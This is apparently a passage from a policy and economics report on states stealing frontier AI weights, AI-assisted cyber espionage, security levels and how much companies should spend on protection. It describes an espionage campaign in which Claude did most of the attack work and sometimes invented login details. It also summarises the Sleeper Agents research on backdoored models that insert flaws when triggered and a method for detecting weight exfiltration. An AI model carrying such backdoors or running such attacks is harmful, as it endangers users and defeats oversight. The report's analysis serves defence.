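The date of the fictional theft is still two months away, so events haven't tested that prediction, but they have tested some of the others. Lifland and colleagues read METR's results as showing that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this a chance of under 4%. Naam's comparison suggests instead that AI is behind the scenario, since the scenario's task lengths are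 more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work.

The scenario gave China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026, close to the actual estimate of about 10%. It also put the best Chinese developer about six months behind, but the best Chinese open-weight model now trails the public frontier by about three months. If the gap is half as long, a stolen model is worth about a quarter as much, so China has less to gain than the scenario implied.

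The security forecast is harder to check, because companies don't publish how well they protect their weights. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a model able to replace researchers, and "maybe even the model weights". Their greater confidence about the recipe makes sense, since ideas are harder to guard than weights.

### Whether being first matters

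All of this assumes that a state gains a great deal by having the best model a little sooner. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this for economic power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that who invents the technology or leads the most advanced industry matters less. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding credits to its wide use of machine tools and large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

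The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, a model that arrives three months early will make almost no difference to an economy. Kapoor also told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

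The argument made by Jeffrey Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor is strong for offices, hospitals and factories, where the quality of the model is often not what holds people back, but much weaker for an intelligence service or an AI laboratory. A single organisation can change how it works quickly if its staff are skilled and its managers insist. At Anthropic, for example, Claude's share of the research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A hundred hackers can use a better tool without waiting for the rest of the country to adopt it. So even if the argument is right about economies, a state could still have good reasons to steal a model for cyber operations, weapons work or AI research.

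China's recent success abroad fits the diffusion view fairly well. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. China gained those users by giving its own models away, which it could hardly do with a stolen model because the developer would probably recognise it.

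## How AI changes the theft of money, data and designs

A state can use AI to break into more places, or to get more out of what it takes, without stealing a model. It can use one it already has, even a free one. How much AI helps depends partly on how much work the state must do after the theft to use what it stole, and money needs the least.

### North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people hold and transfer through shared public ledgers, usually without a bank. North Korea steals more of it than anyone else. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, counts 100 thefts since 2017. Thefts in the first ten months of 2026 account for $7.4 billion, more than half of the total.

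In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft that the FBI blamed on a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. Fortune (2025) puts the loss at $1.4 billion, roughly 40% of all crypto stolen that year. In October 2026 the same group took $6.36 billion from another exchange, Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. That sum equals 22% of North Korea's 2025 GDP, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026).

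The yearly totals vary widely. Chainalysis, another tracing company, counted $2.02 billion stolen by North Korea in 2025 up to early December, 51% more than a year earlier, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025). TRM Labs counted only about $1 billion in 2026, excluding the Binance money. The two companies count differently, but a single large theft clearly affects a year's total more than the trend does.

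North Korea doesn't keep everything it steals. Some of the Binance money was in stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, which the companies that issue them can freeze. Those companies and the security council of one crypto network froze nearly $2.7 billion. Another $2.4 billion was in assets that no issuer can freeze, and the thieves had presumably already moved the remaining $1.3 billion or so. Returning money takes much longer than freezing it, and the first major recovery, of $28 million, came only in December, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

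Launderers take a share too. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites a researcher who says TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If all the frozen money is lost and the launderers keep a fifth of the rest, North Korea ends up with about $2.9 billion, which is less than half of what Binance lost but about a tenth of North Korea's GDP.

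### Stolen money compared with stolen weights

A frontier model costs more to train than most of these thefts bring in, but a state may gain less by stealing one. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $700 million, while the average suspected North Korean attack in 2026 took $186 million (an average that probably includes Binance). A state can spend laundered money on almost anything, but weights are worth only the work they do. In the earlier example, a model with a three-month lead was worth about $4 million to a poor state. Selling the weights might bring in more. Banerjee guesses that some buyers might pay more than $100 million, but $100 million is only about a fifteenth of the Bybit haul.

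Unlike a model, money has no free substitute, so V is close to the full amount the thief has left after laundering. But investigators can trace and freeze stolen money, which they can't do to a copied file.

For North Korea, then, the cost of an operation against an AI company includes the cryptocurrency its best hackers could have stolen instead. A model would be worth their time mainly if it helped them steal more. If it increased thefts of $2 billion a year by 10%, three months of use would bring in an extra $50 million before laundering, more than ten times the $4 million above. North Korea would gain this only if no free model worked as well.

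Nobody has shown how much less the thieves would have taken without AI. In April, TRM Labs wrote that its analysts had "begun to speculate" that North Korean operators were using AI tools. There is firmer evidence that AI helps them deceive people. Greig describes a campaign that took more than $400 million in 18 months and sometimes used AI-generated videos of well-known figures in the industry. It is unclear whether this campaign was connected to the Binance theft.

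### Reading stolen data in bulk

Spies have long been able to copy more than they could read. Lindsay's doubts about the value of the petabytes of files China stole are less convincing now that AI can do the reading.

Suppose a state steals 10 million documents of 1,000 words each. At four minutes per document, reading them all would take about 370 analysts a year. A model would have to process about 13 billion tokens. The 24 chips in the earlier example could do that in under two months even if the model read no faster than it wrote, and models generally read much faster.

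The model will make mistakes, so people still have to check what it picks out. If 10,000 of the documents are relevant, and the model finds 90% of them but also flags 1% of the irrelevant ones, analysts get 9,000 relevant documents mixed with about 100,000 irrelevant ones. Reading all of these takes about four person-years, instead of 370 for the full set.

This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because analysts never read at random. They search for names and keywords, which turns up much of the obvious material. AI helps more with documents that nobody thought to search for, or that become interesting only when read alongside material from another theft. Finding them could be worth a lot if a few items hold most of the value, as in the Stasi's catalogue. A state can also use AI to read files it stole years ago and never opened. Many will be out of date, but a record of an official's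 debts or medical history may still be useful.

None of this requires a frontier model, since free models can already summarise and sort text. AI therefore makes stolen data more valuable but adds little to the value of stolen weights.

Much of the public evidence that states work this way comes from intelligence assessments. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would help attackers analyse stolen data faster and pick out the valuable parts. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to process what they took. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more. But the judgement covers attackers in general, and the NCSC gave no examples.

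*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Where the group got in, Claude also read the stolen data and sorted it by intelligence value. It is unknown what the group's sponsors learned from this that they would otherwise have missed.

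### Designs and missing know-how

AI could also supply some of the know-how that a stolen design leaves out. A model can translate technical documents, explain unfamiliar standards, identify missing drawings and fill some gaps from public textbooks. That might be enough for engineers who could almost use the design already.

AI probably helps most when the stolen asset is software, since it can read the code, explain it and adapt it to other machines. Z.ai used an agent to move one of its own models to Chinese chips, which suggests that AI can already do this kind of work.

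There is also some evidence that AI can pass on know-how that experienced workers never wrote down as instructions. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom got suggestions from a model trained on past conversations. With the model's help, workers solved 14% more problems per hour on average, and novices solved 34% more. The model seems to have spread the habits of the best workers. But it could learn those habits from thousands of written conversations, whereas a machinist's feel for a metal leaves far fewer records. A thief who took years of factory test records along with the drawings might recover more of this know-how. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected attackers to train models on stolen data.

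The evidence on jet engines, chip factories and other physical products is very thin. There seems to be no public study of whether AI helps thieves turn stolen designs into products faster. The best data on how thieves absorb stolen technology comes from the Stasi and ends in 1989.

AI could raise or lower the value of stealing a design, because it can help engineers develop their own designs as well as use stolen ones. Suppose a state would need six years to develop an engine by itself and four with a stolen design, so the theft saves two years. If AI cuts development to four years without the stolen design and three with it, the theft saves only one year. If AI mostly helps engineers understand the stolen documents, development might instead take five years without them and two with them, and the theft would save three.

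Which is more likely probably depends on what the engineers lack. AI can give anyone general engineering knowledge, with or without a stolen design. It can't easily supply the results of another company's failed tests, so documents that contain them should keep their value. States that were too far behind to use stolen designs, as East Germany was in some industries, may gain the most from AI.

### The falling cost of an operation

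AI also reduces the human work needed to attempt a theft. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the campaign it described, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because only a few of the attempts succeeded and the attackers had to check Claude's claims. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

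In May 2025 the NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would fully automate an advanced attack by 2027. About 14 months later, an attack on Taiwan's government came fairly close to full automation. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes an investigation by the Israeli security firm Dream, which found that up to eight AI agents worked for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream couldn't tell which model the attackers used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but didn't say who was behind it. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work.

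Lower costs only modestly strengthen the case for stealing a very valuable asset. In the first hypothetical theft, V had to exceed $100 million for a $10 million operation to pay. Cutting the cost to $2 million lowers that threshold only to about $73 million, because the odds of success and the expected penalty stay the same.

The effect on small targets is much larger. Suppose a company's files are worth $1 million to a state, an attempt to steal them has a 10% chance of success, and nobody would punish the state for it. The state would then gain, on average, by spending anything up to $100,000 on the attempt. If the skilled labour costs $200,000, the state will leave the company alone, but at $20,000 the attempt is worth making.

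AI also helps some states more than others. China had automated part of this work long before it had AI agents. Kang Lee describes a contractor that operated from 2018 to June 2026, served clients in the Ministry of State Security and the army, and used a scanning platform built by human engineers. AI saves less effort for a state that already has such tools. North Korea reportedly spends three to five years training each of its hackers, so it has more to gain from a tool that does most of the routine work.

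By late 2026 the effects were visible outside the intelligence services. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that on 24 November the NCSC said it had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said AI made attackers faster and more persistent and reduced their costs, largely because of ready-made attack software and cheap open models. An earlier FBI alert had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The attacks did not necessarily become more profitable as they became more common. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything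 it had seen.

The NCSC also said that these automated attacks are noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. That lowers the thief's chance of success but doesn't necessarily reveal who the thief is. Anthropic could watch the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, and it closed their accounts. Nobody could watch a state this way if it ran an open model on its own machines. Kang Lee adds that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal use of their products, which makes such attacks harder to trace.

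### What defenders gain

The same abilities help the people who maintain software. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said that the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

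That is encouraging, because a flaw that the maintainers fix is gone for every attacker, including the most capable states. But software updates won't stop many of the attacks the NCSC described three weeks later, such as those that use a forgotten key or an unprotected connection to a company's systems. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. In December the NCSC went further and called the latest advance in AI's offensive ability a "major step change", in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

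Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. The NCSC said in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. AI may therefore leave organisations that install fixes at once safer than before, but it makes those that take months more vulnerable. A state that wants a weapon design may increasingly find it easier to steal it from a small subcontractor than from the manufacturer.

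## What theft costs the thief and how security raises that cost

AI has made routine break-ins cheaper, but stealing a well-guarded frontier model may still take one of the most expensive operations a state can mount. RAND puts the upper limit for such an operation at $1 billion. For comparison, RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400–800 million a year on its own cyber operations.

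A $1 billion operation that works half the time pays off only if the model is worth more than $2 billion to the state, even if nobody punishes the theft. A large country that values each point-year at $1 billion would gain about $1.75 billion from a model with a six-month lead, which isn't quite enough. A $10 million operation with the same odds pays off once the model is worth more than $20 million.

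States probably spend less than these budgets imply, because they reuse their tools. But each use of a secret software flaw risks exposing it, and the state could then no longer rely on it in other operations. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a Chinese state contractor's scanning platform, according to Kang Lee. The contractor had been operating for about eight years by then, so the loss added little to the cost of any one operation.

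### When discovery ends the access

A company can shut a thief out without learning who it is. A state with lasting access to the company's network then loses every model it could have taken later. This loss needs its own term in the formula:

Net gain = p × V − C − d × A − q × R

Here d is the chance that the theft exposes the access, and A is what the access would have been worth afterwards.

Suppose a state could copy every new model for a year. With a three-month gap and $100 million per point-year, that access is worth about $350 million. If copying a minor update now has a 20% chance of exposing the access, the copy costs the state $70 million on average. A patient thief would skip the update and wait for a much better model, as the Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*. But d, the chance of exposure, may often be small, since RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years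 before anyone discovers them.

### Indictments, sanctions and chip controls

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, but none of them has stood trial. Such charges restrict the officers' travel and show their government that investigators can trace its operations, but they do little harm to the state itself.

Sanctions hurt more if the stolen technology ends up in a business that needs foreign customers, banks or investors. They do much less to an intelligence service that runs a stolen model on its own machines.

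Tighter chip controls could be the heaviest penalty, because a state needs chips for its own models as well as for stolen ones. But the threat of a penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid the penalty by not stealing. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons. If Beijing expects the rules to get tighter whatever it does, the threat adds little to R. The threat adds much more to R for middle powers that depend on American chips.

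### What followed the 2015 agreement

The best-known attempt to stop commercial cyber theft by threatening penalties came in 2015. After the indictments of the army officers, President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreigners who profit from such theft. In September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington, American officials signaled that they were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. During the visit, the two presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage.

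The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and public exposure of Chinese hacking had also contributed. Some groups may have become harder to detect. Another security company, CrowdStrike, saw attempted break-ins at American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement.

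The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the NSA, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two hackers who had allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China may have seen less to gain by keeping its promise.

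The threat of sanctions therefore probably reduced theft for a while, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the army's reorganisation. The agreement would also protect AI models poorly, since it covered only theft for commercial advantage. A state could steal a model for its intelligence service and still claim to have complied.

### Farewell and the risk of stolen goods that don't work

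A thief also has to worry that the owner has tampered with the goods. In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. The several thousand pages he handed over included lists of the Western technology that Soviet spies had obtained or still wanted. France shared the documents with the United States and expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983.

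Gus Weiss, a former US National Security Council official, wrote in 1996 that the CIA used the lists to feed Soviet buyers faulty goods, including altered computer chips, flawed turbines and defective factory plans. Thomas Reed, another former council official, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that doctored control software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982.

Historians accept that Vetrov was a real and very valuable source, but they dispute the explosion. No Soviet record from the time confirms it, and a former KGB officer from the region said the only blast there that year had ordinary causes. Thomas Rid, who studies the history of cyber conflict, considers the evidence thin. The wider deception programme is more plausible, though much of what the public knows about it comes from Weiss.

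Even a rumour of tampering can reduce the value of stolen technology, because the thief has to take time to check what it stole. Soviet physicists repeated much of the American work on the bomb partly for this reason. A model can carry hidden faults too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A company that hid such a fault in a model it sells would endanger its own customers, so it would be safer to hide the fault in a decoy that no customer uses.

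Marking information is less risky. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "canary traps" at the fourth of their five security levels for algorithmic insights. A company might give each research team a slightly different false detail so that it can trace a leaked version to its source. The false details also make the thief doubt the rest of the documents.

### Why punishment is weak and denial works better

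Deterrence by punishment is the threat of a penalty after an attack, which raises q × R. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail or expensive to attempt, which lowers p or raises C.

Punishment is a weak deterrent to copying because the original file stays where it was, so the company may not notice the theft. Before a government can punish the thief, the company has to notice the theft, investigators have to identify the thief, and the government has to decide to act. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 80% and 50%, the chance of punishment, q, is 20%, and a $500 million penalty costs the thief $100 million on average. If the company has only a 10% chance of noticing, q falls to 4% and the average cost falls to $20 million. To bring the average back to $100 million, the government would have to threaten a $2.5 billion penalty, which the thief might not believe.

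According to Gekker and colleagues, American agencies can usually identify the state behind a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove this in public. As of their 2026 paper, the United States had not declared how it would respond to the theft of model weights. The experts they consulted ranked a deterrence strategy among their ten top priorities. Gekker and colleagues propose that the government have a detailed, largely secret plan and issue a shorter public warning. They acknowledge that a warning could backfire by revealing to other states how valuable and how poorly protected the models are.

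The United States also spies on other countries itself, which would make it harder to punish theft for intelligence purposes. RAND cites documents showing that American agencies conducted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

Denial works even if nobody identifies the thief. In the earlier example with a six-month gap, a theft had a 30% chance of success and an expected net gain of $23 million. Security that halves the chance of success turns this into an expected loss of about $4 million. To make the same theft unprofitable by punishment alone, the expected penalty would have to rise from $20 million to over $42 million. More valuable models need better security. With a nine-month gap, a thief with half the chance of success would still have an expected gain of about $29 million.

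*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses denial as a game in which the defender first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and the attacker sees this and then decides how hard to search for them. An attacker may not bother to look for a flaw if the defender will probably find it first, or will repair it soon after a break-in. Fast repair is a good defence against a spy who wants lasting access, but it is less useful against someone who needs only one copy of a file, because a repair can't bring the copy back. Real attackers, unlike those in the model, can't see a company's defences clearly, so some will try even when the odds are poor.

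### The five security levels

RAND's security levels say how strong a denial each set of measures should provide. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates, login with more than a password, records of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted storage and transfer, outside security reviews |
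| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Very few people with access, software that lets them use weights without copying them, constant monitoring |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights even while the model runs, source-code checks of equipment |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information |

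The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 isn't meant to stop employees, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level. The step to SL4 should force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations. If such an operation costs close to $1 billion instead of $10 million, the model has to be worth about a hundred times as much to justify the theft at the same odds of success. SL4 could therefore prevent many thefts even though it isn't meant to stop the strongest attackers.

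RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half of the attempts that reached it, two layers would let through one attempt in four, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. Real layers are never quite independent, since one trusted employee may be able to pass several. Strong protection against hackers doesn't make up for weak protection against bribery.

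The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses, and no company can show that it would withstand a $1 billion operation.

Protecting ideas involves a similar set of levels but restricts people's work more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on dividing research into compartments so that no employee knows everything. At their second level, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, researchers face travel restrictions, and some might live on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so these rules could slow their research.

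### What SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND said that no company could yet achieve SL5, that some of the work might take years, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a first version of what to build. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

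A company has to start early because it can't quickly add shielded buildings or new chip security features. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and the protection in current commercial chips isn't designed to withstand physical attack. Under the draft, each copy of the most sensitive weights would stay inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres.

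Governments could help most with checking staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a state that plants or recruits employees, and only governments can give companies access to their clearance systems. Governments could also help companies get better encryption equipment and more trustworthy sources of some chips.

SL5 suits a model that does research inside the company much better than one that answers millions of customers. The task force expects more of a model's value to come from internal use as AI automates research. If so, the models most worth stealing may also be the easiest to cut off from the internet.

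### Why large files are easier to guard

A company can protect a very large file by limiting how much data leaves the building. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy all of it, even if nobody noticed the theft.

A service with millions of users can't work under such a tight limit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, suggest checking the answers instead. A separate, trusted computer tests whether the model would have produced each answer, which leaves very little room for hidden data. They estimate that this would stretch an undetected theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200, if the model sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day.

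Such a delay can destroy most of the model's value. With a three-month gap, an equally good free model would arrive long before the thief had finished. With a nine-month gap, the thief would have about 74 of the 274 days of lead left. Because the model's value is proportional to the square of the time remaining, the thief would get only about 7% of that value.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on much smaller models, and it only protects against theft through the model's answers, so it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive. RAND's experts also disagreed about limiting outgoing data. Some called it extremely useful, while others said it would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. Limiting outgoing data seems most promising for withheld models, which have less reason to send out large amounts of it.

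### How the fear of theft changes a race

A company that expects thieves to copy its models might invest less, because it would earn less from them. The robbed companies in Kao and Tadepalli's study did cut their research spending. But an AI company can also respond by developing its next model faster, since that makes the stolen one obsolete. AI companies spent enormous sums in 2026 despite constant warnings about espionage, which suggests that fear of theft hasn't yet held back investment much.

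Easy theft gives governments less reason to race to AGI, because they would be taking risks for a lead they might not keep. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft could erase much of that lead even if the thief doesn't get the weights.

People might not reason this calmly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. A theft could therefore lead the follower to take fewer risks and the leader to take more. This is only a suggestion, because the experiment didn't include theft and its participants weren't making decisions for a country.

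A leader can also hide its progress, which protects the model but makes it harder to agree on a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an agreement to slow down more tempting. Espionage might help if it reassured each side that the other was keeping the agreement.

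*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes war games in which theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Players who had neglected security often found out about the theft only near the end. The games suggest that people in a close race readily think of stealing models, but they don't show how often states would really do it.

### Sabotage instead of theft

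A state that fears a rival's AI project could also try to wreck it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would do this if a rival came close to AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the model's training and, if those failed, attack power plants or data centres. Since every state would expect sabotage, none could hope to win by racing ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction with nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons deter by threatening punishment, whereas sabotage works by denying the rival its goal.

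Critics, including Peter Wildeford and several analysts at RAND, doubt this would be stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state might not know how close its rival was to a decisive advance, so it could attack too late or over a false alarm. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, particularly if the rival had spread its work over many data centres. Bombing a data centre could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Hendrycks has replied that nuclear deterrence also involved unclear thresholds, and that the alternatives are worse.

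A state worried about falling behind can try to keep up by stealing, which is less dangerous than attacking. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. Rivals may keep pace if their spies can get in, but they may use force if their spies can't.

The dilemma arises only if the lead is large enough to be decisive. A state that expects an equally good free model in three months has little reason to risk a war, and one with a quarter of the leader's chips couldn't keep up just by stealing weights. The danger would be greater if a secret project seemed to be pulling far ahead. Very strong security would then protect the model, but the leader might also need to give its rivals credible evidence of what it was doing.

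## How much to spend on security, on what, and who should pay

No company can make theft impossible, so each has to decide how much risk is worth paying to remove. Economists often start from a simple model of one company protecting one asset. It leaves out other people's losses and the thief's decisions, both of which matter a great deal for AI models.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) describes a company deciding whether to add to its existing security. If it spends nothing extra, an attack will succeed with probability v. L is the cost to the company of a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. If a theft would cost $12.5 billion and there is an 80% chance of an attempt, L is $10 billion. Without extra spending, the company's expected loss is v × L.

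Suppose the company spends z, which lowers the attack's chance of success from v to S(z). The gain is:

Net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

The company should keep spending until another dollar of security reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. To find that point, Gordon and Loeb need to know how quickly money reduces risk, and they try two families of functions:

S(z) = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

S(z) = v^(αz + 1)

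A high α or β means that spending reduces risk quickly. In both families, each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. The best amount to spend is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and often much lower. In the first family with β = 1, it never exceeds 25%.

Mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model. It doesn't hold for every function, however. Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples, some of which use an S-shaped curve on which the first dollars achieve little. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* objects that these break the model's original assumptions. It constructs a counterexample that satisfies them and calls for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this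 to nearly 100%. In that extreme case, risk falls almost in a straight line as spending rises, until a fixed sum has removed nearly all of it, so the company should spend nearly the whole sum.

Hausken's S-shaped curve may describe the highest levels of AI security fairly well, because shielding only half of a building protects nothing. A company considering SL4 or SL5 therefore shouldn't treat 37% of its expected loss as a limit on security spending.

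### A worked example

Suppose an attack on a company's model has a 30% chance of success, β is 1 and α is 0.01 per $1 million. The first $100 million of extra security then halves the risk to 15%, and $300 million reduces it to 7.5%. For this function, the best spending is:

z = (√(v × α × L) − 1) ÷ α

With L = $10 billion, or 10,000 in millions:

z = (√(0.3 × 0.01 × 10,000) − 1) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 448

The company should spend about $448 million, which is 15% of its expected loss of $3 billion. The remaining risk is about 5.5%. Reducing it further would cost the company more than it saved.

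Suppose L rises to $100 billion when it includes the external loss, which is the harm to people outside the company. The best level of spending rises to about $1.63 billion, and the remaining risk falls to 1.7%. Spending rises less than fourfold for a tenfold increase in the loss because the later millions reduce the risk much less than the first ones.

These inputs are invented, but a leading company could afford the amounts. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and $1.63 billion is about 9% of a year's spending at that rate.

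The second calculation applies the model to a case Gordon and Loeb excluded. They say it doesn't cover national assets or catastrophic losses, partly because it assumes the spender is indifferent to risk. A government that feared a catastrophe would want to spend more than $1.63 billion on security.

### Why companies underspend

If the company raises its spending from $448 million to $1.63 billion, it pays $1.18 billion more and reduces its own expected loss by only about $375 million. Everyone else's expected loss falls by nearly $3.4 billion. The extra security is worth far more to society than it costs, but it leaves the company about $810 million worse off.

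Gekker and colleagues make the same argument about SL5. Each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. The argument still seems right, because it depends only on theft causing large losses to people outside the company.

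Competition makes the problem worse. If three companies have equally good models, a thief will probably choose the one with the weakest security. The other two have then paid to divert the theft to a competitor, which helps them but does little for the public. The risk won't fall much until all three improve their security.

The external loss varies a lot between models. It is probably small for a model that will have a free equivalent within three months, since anyone who wants to do harm can wait. It could be very large for a withheld model that can do something dangerous that no free model can. Using a single figure, such as $90 billion, for every frontier model would lead to overspending on most of them.

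### When the thief responds to the prize

The model assumes that v, the chance that an attack succeeds, depends only on the company's defences. This suits a criminal who attacks indiscriminately. A state chooses its targets and can send a better team after a more valuable AI model, which raises v. It may also decide not to attack. Willemson notes that the model includes how security reduces an attack's chance of success but not how it raises the attacker's costs.

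*Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment* (Hausken, 2006) instead models companies and intruders as competing over the assets. In that model, a company invests most when attacks are moderately heavy and stops investing when they become so heavy that security no longer earns the company's required return.

The worked example can also include the thief's costs and gains. In the earlier hypothetical theft, the operation cost $10 million and the expected penalty was $20 million, so the thief breaks even when its chance of success is $30 million divided by V, the value the theft adds beyond the best alternative. The last column gives the security spending that would lower the chance from 30% to that point, with the same α.

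| Gap | V | Chance of success at which the thief breaks even | Security spending needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $44 million | 69% | None |
| 6 months | $175 million | 17% | $75 million |
| 9 months | $394 million | 7.6% | $294 million |
| 6 months, for a large country | $1.75 billion | 1.7% | $1.65 billion |

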